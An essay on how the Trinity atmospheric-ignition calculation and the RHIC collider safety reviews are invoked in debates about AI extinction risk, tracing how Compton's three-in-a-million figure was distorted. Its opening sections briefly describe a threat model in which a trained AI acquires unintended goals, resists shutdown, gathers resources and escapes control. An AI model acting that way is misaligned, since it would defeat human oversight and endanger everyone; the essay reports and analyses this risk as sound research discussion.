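# The atmospheric-ignition and collider precedents in arguments about AI risk

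## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

The atmospheric-ignition and collider precedents are two episodes in which physicists asked, before running an experiment, whether it could destroy the world. People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite both, usually to make a point about how much risk AI companies should be willing to take. The comparison is part of a broader habit of likening AI to nuclear weapons, which now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Much of that broader discussion concerns arms races, treaties and who controls a dangerous technology, while the two precedents concern the narrower question of what people should do when they suspect that their own work might accidentally kill everyone.

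In 1942, physicists working on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared atmospheric ignition: the explosion might be hot enough to start a reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emil Konopinski, Hans Bethe and others studied the problem and found no reasonable prospect of this happening. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Most of the modern comparison relies on a remark by Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million.

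The other episode concerns particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at high speed so that physicists can study the results. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts the public alarm in 1999 over media reports that a new American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might create miniature black holes. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the scenario that was studied most closely, a "killer strangelet". This is a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would convert the ordinary matter it touched until nothing remained of the planet. Two groups of physicists replied with theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. They also argued that similar collisions already occur in nature, since cosmic rays, fast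 particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. RHIC began operating in 2000. Similar fears arose in 2008 about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which also went into operation.

In the AI debate, the counterpart to the burning atmosphere is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in all important cognitive abilities. The mathematician Häggström (2025) outlines the reasons for fearing it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so a system may end up with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. If it is also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they may be unable to stop it.

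Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control over AI is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats a finding of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that some experts thought a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because so much was at stake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, finds most components of such a scenario only weakly plausible, but concludes that the uncertainty is large enough to justify studying it.

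People in the field often summarize their view as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is loose, so two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to make weapons and systems escaping human control. Losing control also doesn't have to mean extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

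### The usual argument

Most people who bring up the precedents have something like this in mind:

1. The physicists would have stopped if the risk of global catastrophe had been more than a few in a million.
2. AI developers themselves say that the risk from advanced AI is several percent or more.
3. The cases are alike in the respects that matter.
4. So AI developers should stop, or at least slow down.

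*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains one of the fuller versions. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now the chief AI officer of Meta. They worry that in a race between states, officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with Compton's tolerance of three in a million, and want today's to stay near it. They accept the comparison but do not go on to step 4, because they think a voluntary halt is unworkable. Without a means of verification, each state would fear that its rivals were continuing in secret. They recommend instead that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

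Premise 1 is a historical claim with little documentation. It rests on an interview published fourteen years after the test, and Kent could find nothing in the physicists' own analysis from which anyone could have derived such a number.

Premise 2 is easier to document. In September 2026, for instance, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. But his figure is an estimate of the risk, whereas Compton's is an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which he would still have gone ahead. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may find it appalling and stay in her job in the hope of reducing it. To judge her employer by her estimate, the argument must also assume, usually without saying so, that a company that believes the risk is 10% and keeps building has shown that it will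 tolerate 10%. Some sceptics object before this step. The science writer Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real dispute is over the framing, which he says the AI industry has set for itself, and that arguing about probabilities misses it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Trinity was a single explosion, and the physicists had a theory they could use to calculate its effects. AI companies release one model after another, and Häggström notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger in any of them. Not all of these differences weaken the argument. He thinks the lack of an estimate is a reason for more restraint, and if each release carries its own risk, the risks add up.

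### What the numbers mean

People in this debate compare figures of different kinds. A risk estimate is a figure for how probable an outcome is. A risk bound is only an upper limit on that probability, and the true value may be much lower. Suppose a woman has driven over an old bridge a thousand times without it collapsing. If the chance of collapse had been three in a thousand on each crossing, she would have had less than a 5% chance of getting this far, so she can be fairly sure that the true chance is lower than that. This gives her a bound, but for all she knows, the real risk is one in a billion. An engineer who measures the steel and the traffic and arrives at one in ten million has an estimate.

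The collider figures are bounds, much like the driver's. Kent stresses that all the physicists' astronomical evidence is consistent with a true risk of exactly zero. Buck's interview, by contrast, contains an estimate as well as the threshold, because Compton reportedly added that the calculated risk was slightly below his limit. Kent recommends that anyone who has only a bound assume the worst and ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound allows.

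Probabilities also differ in where they come from. A frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials. When an insurer says that three houses in a thousand flood each year in a certain valley, anyone can check the records. A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something. A man who says there is a 70% chance that his sister will marry her boyfriend is giving a credence, because there are no repeated trials of that event to consult.

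A p(doom) is a degree of belief, because there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. In Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He said he did not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity either survives or doesn't. Axios observes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

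A credence can still be a reason for caution. A driver who is only 90% sure that her brakes work should not start down the mountain. But a credence about a unique event has no outside check. Two careful people can look at the same facts and arrive at 1% and 50%, and no count of past cases would settle who is right.

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If a ferry carries 200 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking with everyone aboard, there are 0.2 expected deaths per crossing. Häggström calculates 8,000 expected deaths for an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. At a 10% chance, the figure is 800 million. Kent applied the measure to the colliders and found that a risk bound physicists had called safe allowed up to 120 expected deaths.

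People disagree about how much weight the product of probability and loss deserves. Häggström himself does not treat it as decisive when the probability is minute, because a large enough loss can then outweigh every other consideration, as eternity does in Pascal's wager. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, makes the related objection that once extinction is included in the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it starts to look tolerable. Kent, by contrast, argues that rational people are averse to risk, so a small chance of losing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of people. The Pascalian objection has much less force at 10%, which is not a minute probability. The problem at that level is the estimate itself and how people arrived at it.

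### Five conclusions from the same cases

The argument for stopping is only one use of the precedents. At least five conclusions are in circulation, and they do not all agree:

- *Threshold*: tolerate only a near-zero risk of global catastrophe.
- *Method*: calculate the risk before you act.
- *Warning*: the physicists went ahead while they were still uncertain, and AI developers may do the same.
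- *Permission*: going ahead under some risk can be right.
- *Reassurance*: earlier fears of this kind proved groundless.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a threshold from the comparison. Others draw the method of calculating the risk, but disagree about who bears the burden. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper that the physicist Max Tegmark wrote with three students, calls the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant" and argues that any progress towards quantifying it would be valuable. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a press report archived by News Sniffer, Tegmark says the companies building such systems have a duty to calculate the risk. Homeland Security Newswire also praises the bomb physicists for doing the physics, but wants the people who raise the alarm to provide extraordinary evidence.

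The threshold and the warning are hard to reconcile. On the first view, the physicists were models of restraint, while Häggström, who draws the warning, thinks they took a chance with everybody's life. He points to the last sentence of their written analysis, which says that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental support make further work "highly desirable", but the test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but, as he says, those in charge at the time did not. He sees an eerie similarity in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. The report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own, and said that further research was needed.

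Compton's figure of three in a million supports setting a limit on risk, but it also implies that some risk is acceptable, because it is above zero. Anyone who admires Compton for having a limit has to admit that, on Buck's account, he was prepared to run a risk just below it on behalf of people he had not asked. People still disagree about how high a limit may be and what could justify it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk at which a person would still let AI development continue. Häggström reports that Aaronson sets his own at 2%, more than six thousand times Compton's figure, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them.

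The economist Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, makes the general argument that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. Some of his examples fit poorly. When Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that the iPhone would never win a significant share of the market, he underestimated a technology, which is nearly the opposite of fearing it too much. Recombinant DNA, made by splicing together genetic material from different organisms, is a better example. Biologists drew up strict guidelines for it in the 1970s and relaxed many of them over the following decades, as the experiments proved mostly safe. Paul Berg, who had helped to lead that effort, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks. But according to AI Impacts, he added that they had had no data to go on and that it had been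 sensible to be prudent.

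## The atmospheric calculation and Compton's figure, 1942 to 1959

The physicist Edward Teller, who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition in 1942, three years before the first bomb test. That date comes from later retellings such as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In Hackaday's version, Teller worried that the heat might make hydrogen in the air and in water fuse into helium. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more hydrogen, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Some people had the same worry about the oceans. The physicists' eventual written analysis deals mostly with nitrogen, which makes up almost four-fifths of the air.

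Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, thought little of the idea from the start. By the time of the test he had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe gave much of the credit to Emil Konopinski, "a very good calculator" to whom Teller had given the problem. He said Konopinski and another physicist had shown that it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire.

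Konopinski, Teller and C. Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Most of the argument depends on a single comparison that requires little physics to follow.

### The energy budget of burning air

Nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel one another, and in ordinary air they don't come close enough to fuse. In extremely hot air, some move fast enough to collide and fuse anyway, and each fusion releases energy that heats the surrounding air. This becomes a chain reaction only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Konopinski and his colleagues therefore compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were greater at every temperature, the reaction would die out as the air cooled, however hot the bomb had made the air.

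To estimate the energy gained, the physicists considered the reaction they feared most, between two nitrogen nuclei. The other common nuclei in air, such as oxygen, are much more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways, but the physicists assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when the nuclei form magnesium and emit an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. (Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 MeV.) Another reaction between nitrogen nuclei releases more than 17.7 MeV, but it is rare and gives off energy as gamma rays, which could not keep the chain going.

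They also needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse, which nobody had measured. Physicists express this as a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, in units called barns. The team assumed two barns, which amounts to supposing that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. They had some reason to think this was far too high, since the highest values measured for nitrogen's reactions with neutrons and alpha particles were around an eighth of a barn. But those were different reactions, and the team had a policy "of exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. They did the calculation once as if slow nuclei fused as readily as fast ones, then again with a more realistic allowance for the repulsion between nuclei.

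Measurements since the 1970s suggest that the true cross section probably never exceeds one barn. Halving the cross section halves the energy gained, so this one exaggeration made the danger look at least twice as great as it was.

The losses come from electrons. At such temperatures electrons break free of their atoms, and the nuclei pass energy to them in collisions. An electron is thousands of times lighter than a nucleus, so it swerves sharply whenever it passes one, and each swerve gives off radiation. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air the reaction would have to reach next. The electrons settle at a temperature lower than that of the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The team solved for that temperature to find the total loss.

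They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It falls as the air gets hotter and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV. (Physicists also use this unit of energy for temperature, and 10 MeV is more than a hundred billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.) Even then, the air would lose 1.6 units of energy for every unit that fusion supplied. The physicists found the decline "disquieting", but the 1.6 figure applies only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could have produced in a large mass of air, and only if nitrogen was as reactive as they had pretended.

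A bomb would also have to heat a great deal of air. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction would travel about 57 metres through air, so if the hot region were much smaller than that, the alpha particles would carry their energy into the cold air beyond. The team therefore calculated what it would take to heat a sphere with a radius of 57 metres, which holds roughly a thousand tonnes of air. Even if all of the bomb's energy went into heating this air, about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium would have to undergo fission. The team thought that at most 1% of the energy would be available in practice, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, most of which did not undergo fission.

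Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more concerned about a "super-bomb", not yet built, that would burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, because less of its energy would go into radiation. They estimated that such a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to produce the dangerous temperature. Even then, radiation crossing such a large heated region would hit electrons and gain energy from them, so it would carry away more heat. This is the reverse of the Compton effect, which Arthur Compton discovered in the 1920s. The team expected this heat loss to stop the reaction within a distance that was short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

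They also considered the oceans as a source of hydrogen for the air. An explosion at sea could throw up steam, whose hydrogen nuclei might react with nitrogen. Two of these reactions would release enough energy, but one needs a rare form of nitrogen. The other probably had only half the target area they had already assumed for two nitrogen nuclei, so steam would not increase the danger.

They did not claim a complete proof. They allowed for a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the spreading wave they had analysed. They also pointed out that a reaction could die out within a few hundred metres and still be a catastrophe for the whole world, through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. In the summary, they called a chain reaction in air "impossible" even with enormous bombs, but at the end they concluded only that it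 would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was less likely still. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

### What the physicists had worked out before the test

IFPAN, the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates the Los Alamos report to April 1946, and an archived copy is dated August of that year. Both dates are at least eight months after the Trinity test, so the report cannot have been the basis for clearing the bomb for firing, although the calculations behind it may have been. Accounts of this episode often get the order of events wrong. Hackaday, for example, has Teller and Konopinski publishing their findings some six months before the test.

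Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, made the opposite mistake in an account the centre published. He wrote that calculations showing why ignition was impossible came only after the test, and concluded that people should assess the risks of new technologies, including AI, beforehand. That conclusion may be sound, but the history doesn't support it. According to The Economist, Bethe had done his calculation before July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes the 1946 report as a summary of calculations, which is consistent with the physicists writing up work they had already done.

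However, the evidence for the earlier work is mostly second-hand. Bethe's recollection dates from 1991, and as quoted in undefined314, he mentions Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, but gives no year for Konopinski's result. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 1946 argument existed on the day of the test, though the basic comparison of energy gained and lost probably did. The passages on a deuterium bomb may reflect postwar thinking at Los Alamos, when scientists there were considering much larger weapons.

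Häggström, who draws a warning from the case, treats the closing call for further work as a caveat the physicists had when they went ahead with the test. They can't have had it in that form, because they wrote it afterwards. He could reply that the gaps behind the caveat were at least as wide in 1945, when nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and the argument was no simpler. That is a fair reply, but it concerns what was known in July 1945, which the later document shows only indirectly. How much weight these gaps deserve has since become part of a wider dispute about what AI developers should learn from the test.

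### Did Fermi put the risk at 10%?

Matheny also writes that, by one account, Enrico Fermi thought the probability of igniting the atmosphere was as high as 10%, more than 30,000 times the limit that Compton is supposed to have set. Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor and was among the best physicists alive, so his opinion would matter. The figure would also change the comparison with AI, because the physicists would then have gone ahead even though Fermi gave odds similar to those that some AI developers give today.

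The 10% figure is poorly supported. Matheny does not name the account it comes from, and his next sentence misdates the calculations. The Economist tells a milder story, in which Fermi, just before the test, offered his colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist calls the bet mischievous, and it is a poor guide to what he believed. Nobody could collect on the end of the world, so he could offer almost any odds without meaning them. The 10% may have come from this joke, but neither Matheny nor The Economist connects the two. Without a source from the time, the figure is best treated as hearsay.

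### Compton's three in a million

Compton's figure is better sourced, because it comes from a published interview with a man who was there. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote up the interview as "The bomb – the end of the world?" in the *American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, on 8 March 1959. According to Kent, Compton said he would have called off the tests if anyone had proved that the risk was above his limit of three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

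That wording is more permissive than most retellings suggest. Taken literally, it means that Compton would have stopped if someone had proved that the risk was too high. This is a weaker limit than requiring proof that the risk was low enough, because it allows the project to go ahead when nobody knows the risk. Compton may not have intended the distinction, and Buck may not have recorded his exact words. But anyone who wants to use his rule as a model has to decide which kind of proof it required.

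Inside Science quotes another remark from the interview, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity. Someone who meant this literally would not have accepted any risk, even two in a million. The two statements would be consistent if Compton used "three in a million" loosely, for a chance small enough to ignore.

The remark about the Nazis also helps to date the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, place the physicists' fear after the defeat of Nazi Germany, and have Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, ask Compton what the acceptable threshold should be. But nobody would have weighed global catastrophe against Nazi rule once Germany had surrendered, in May 1945. If Compton said anything like this at the time, it was while a German bomb still seemed possible, and probably closer to 1942. The date matters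 for how people use the number because, on Kent's reading of the interview, Compton thought a risk of about three in a million was roughly the most that anyone could accept for the sake of the Allied wartime effort to develop atomic weapons, and was not proposing a limit for technology in general.

Kent mainly objects that such a figure could not be derived from the 1946 report. The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two rates of energy. To turn it into a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely it was that their assumptions were wrong by a factor of 1.6 or more in the dangerous direction, and they had no basis for doing so. They had made each assumption as pessimistic as they reasonably could and shown that the air would still cool.

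An engineer can reason in much the same way about a shelf. She assumes that the books are all the heaviest kind and the wood is the weakest the shop sells, and finds that the shelf will hold 1.6 times the load. She has good reason to be confident, but her calculation doesn't show that the shelf has a three-in-a-million chance of falling. If it does fall, the cause will probably be something she left out, such as a badly fitted bracket. In the atmospheric case, this would be the less simple way of burning that the report leaves open, and the physicists didn't estimate its probability.

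In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe, then 93, about the puzzle, and Bethe replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe regarded the analysis as definitive. He thought the conditions for ignition could not arise in any plausible way, so the analysis did not support any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and said it was "far, far too large".

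Bethe was well placed to judge the physics, though not necessarily to know what Compton had been thinking decades earlier. His last remark applies to only part of what Compton reportedly said. A risk estimate is far too large if the real risk is much smaller or zero, but the most risk that someone will accept is a choice, which physics can't show to be mistaken. So Compton could have invented his limit and still have meant it. It is hard to believe, though, that a calculation then came out just below it. No such calculation is known, so the "slightly less" looks like the limit repeated as if it were a result.

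Kent thinks Compton probably did make the statement and doubts that Buck misunderstood him altogether. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct her account, although he could easily have done so and it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent's inference is reasonable, but Compton's silence is not strong evidence. Compton died in 1962, three years after the article appeared, and Kent notes that it caused no controversy, so Compton may never have felt pressure to respond.

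### How the number changed

People soon repeated the figure without its source. According to Hackaday, the fear of ignition revived in the 1970s in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In a mailing-list message, Clark (2001) wrote that he too had heard the figure of three parts in a million but could not remember where. He also believed that Bethe had proved ignition extremely unlikely but not impossible, which is close to The Economist's "almost certainly impossible" but not to Bethe's own later statements. Kent found the 1946 report of the physicists' analysis freely available when he first drafted his paper, but by 2003 Los Alamos had closed access to it, presumably because of security concerns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is now public again.

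Writing about AI brought the number back to prominence in 2025, in several versions. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives it correctly as three in a million. A press report archived by News Sniffer cites the Buck interview but gives the odds as slightly less than "one in three million". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats that version, crediting the *Guardian*. Three in a million is one in 333,333, so the press version is nine times smaller.

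Both press reports were about work by Tegmark and his students, whose paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gives yet another number. It says that Compton and his colleagues estimated the probability of ignition to be less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's figure and 90 times the one in the press. This is technically compatible with the interview, since anything below three in a million is also below three in 100,000, but the most likely explanation is a slip in the exponent. Tegmark and his students signal some doubt by calling the story "apocryphal", although they named the Compton constant after it.

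The meaning of the number also changed. The paper by Tegmark and his students gives only an estimate and omits Compton's limit. In the press version, which also omits the limit, Compton calculates the odds himself and then approves the test. Both accounts describe how dangerous the physicists supposedly thought the bomb was, but not how much danger they would have tolerated.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the limit but call it a "6σ" threshold, without explaining the term. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. If values follow a bell curve, only about one in a billion is six or more standard deviations above the average. Read this way, a six-sigma threshold is roughly 3,000 times stricter than three in a million.

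The label probably comes from "Six Sigma", a method for reducing defects in manufacturing. Engineers who use it assume that a machine's average will drift over time by one and a half sigma. This leaves four and a half sigma between the average and the limit, which corresponds to 3.4 defects in a million. That is close enough to Compton's figure to explain the label, but a physicist who didn't know the convention would take it to mean a much lower probability. The label could also make readers think the figure came from repeated trials, like a factory's defect rate, when the Manhattan Project had only one atmosphere and had never run the test.

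The table compares the versions. The last column applies each probability to the eight billion people alive today to show the difference in scale.

| Version | Where it appears | Compared with Buck's figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a million | The Buck interview, as Kent reports it; Hendrycks and colleagues | The same | 24,000 |
| One in three million | News Sniffer; PC Gamer | 9 times smaller | About 2,700 |
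| Three in 100,000 | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | 10 times larger | 240,000 |
| Six sigma on a bell curve, without the manufacturing convention | A possible reading of the label in Hendrycks and colleagues | About 3,000 times smaller | About 8 |

These differences hardly matter if the aim is only to contrast Compton with an AI developer who puts the risk at 10%, because even the largest version of his figure is more than 3,000 times smaller. They would matter a great deal if a company had to show that it met the standard, as some people have proposed since 2025, because a system could pass under the paper's version and fail under the newspaper's by a factor of 90.

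## Collider safety reviews and the dispute over acceptable risk, 1999 to 2010

The collider scare began on the letters page of *Scientific American* in July 1999. Walter Wagner had written in about the danger of black holes being created by RHIC, the new collider at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but he also mentioned a strangelet disaster, which he called "not plausible". Reporters promptly began asking about it. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) notes the irony that a physicist trying to calm one fear had set off another.

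Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. They finished by the end of September 1999, according to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). They then revised their report as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues). Also in September 1999, three theorists at CERN produced their own analysis, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999).

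### What might have gone wrong

A black hole forms when enough mass packs into a small enough space. RHIC collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. To favor black hole formation, Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all of a collision's energy ended up in one tiny, flattened volume. Gravity there would still be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of 10²².

Vacuum decay would be worse than a black hole because it would spread beyond the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. A violent enough collision might knock a small region into the lower state. The change would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

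The physicists spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind. Quarks of the same kind can't share a state, so when many crowd together, some have to take high-energy states. A third kind makes more low-energy states available, which might make a strangelet more stable than a nucleus with the same number of quarks. Nuclei would not turn into strange matter by themselves, because dozens of quarks would have to change at once. But a strangelet that already existed might grow by absorbing nuclei.

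Whether a strangelet grew would depend on its electric charge. A positive one would surround itself with electrons, as a nucleus does, and sit harmlessly in whatever it landed in. A negative one would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei. That would make it positive until it captured enough electrons to turn negative again, and the cycle would repeat. Dar and colleagues calculated that once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. If nothing stopped it, the planet would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

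### Theory and cosmic rays

The physicists gave two kinds of argument that RHIC was safe, one of them theoretical. For RHIC to make a dangerous strangelet, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collisions would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last two. Strangelets would be fragile and cold compared with the fireball of a gold collision, and the physicists repeated a comparison between producing one there and making an ice cube in a furnace.

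Using a model that fitted data from an older, less powerful Brookhaven accelerator, they also estimated that one collision in 10⁴⁶ would produce a typical dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions in ten years, for a total probability of 2 in 10³⁵. They expected the true chance to be even lower, because in most models higher energies make strangelets harder to form. If so, RHIC was safer in this respect than machines that had already run without incident.

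The other reassurance, the cosmic-ray argument, relies less on theory. Cosmic rays often collide at higher energies than any collider can reach, so if such collisions could cause a catastrophe, astronomers should see the results. (Nobody has a natural record of this kind for AI.)

The cosmic-ray argument is simplest for vacuum decay. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions that had happened close enough and long enough ago for a spreading bubble to have reached the Earth. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, the number is about 10⁴⁷. None of them set off a bubble, so 200 billion more collisions would have at most about a 2-in-10³⁶ chance of doing so. Gold nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays, so Jaffe and colleagues gave a weaker bound for them of 2 in 10²⁶.

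### What the Moon's survival shows

To assess the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays and whose surface is rich in iron, a fairly heavy nucleus. They calculated that cosmic-ray iron had struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, at energies like those of the older Brookhaven machine, yet the Moon had not turned into strange matter.

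But a cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a stationary target, so the debris flies onwards. At RHIC two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so anything they make may be almost at rest. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it next hit a nucleus. A strangelet made on the Moon might therefore break up before it could come to rest and start absorbing matter, while one made at RHIC could survive long enough to do so.

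To bound the risk, the physicists had to assume how fast newly made strangelets would move. Jaffe and colleagues thought a few would be slow enough to survive in lunar soil, and used a figure of one in a million. That makes the 10²⁸ collisions equivalent to 10²². Since the Moon survived, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is probably below about one in 10²² per collision. For RHIC's 200 billion collisions over ten years, this gives a bound of 2 in 100 billion.

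That figure also assumes that iron at lower energies is as dangerous as gold at RHIC's energy. Counting only collisions of nuclei as heavy as gold, or only those at RHIC's full energy, leaves far fewer lunar collisions. With both requirements, the effective number falls to 200 billion, the same number RHIC would produce, and the Moon's survival then gives no assurance that RHIC is safe.

Dar and colleagues set aside the argument from the Moon's survival and assumed the worst case, that strangelets formed only at rest between the two colliding nuclei. They considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in deep space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift with the surrounding gas, end up inside new stars and consume them. Each star's destruction would look much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so such strangelets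 must be extremely rare. The resulting upper bound on the risk is 2 in 100 million over ten years. It rises to 2 in a million if the Earth's destruction could take up to a billion years.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted a little longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest near RHIC and start to grow, but one in space would decay long before any star formed. They thought this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that no bound based on observation alone was wholly satisfactory.

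The last column of the table multiplies each bound by the world population of about six billion at the time.

| Analysis | Main assumption | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, from the Moon | Iron at lower energies is as dangerous as gold at RHIC | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, from the Moon | One nucleus must be as heavy as gold, but lower energies will do | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
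| Jaffe and colleagues, from the Moon | Iron will do, but only at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, from the Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energies | None | No limit |
| Dar and colleagues, from supernovae | Strangelets form only at rest, but last long enough to enter a star | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

### Reassurances that went too far

The physicists at first presented these bounds as proof of safety. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent replied that this doesn't follow, because their bound of 2 in a billion a year adds up to roughly one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. Dar and colleagues had shown only that RHIC was unlikely to destroy the Earth early in such a run.

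The Brookhaven panel made a worse mistake in the first version of its report. The lunar bounds there were ten times weaker than those in the table, and the panel described even a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and suspected that the panel had confused itself.

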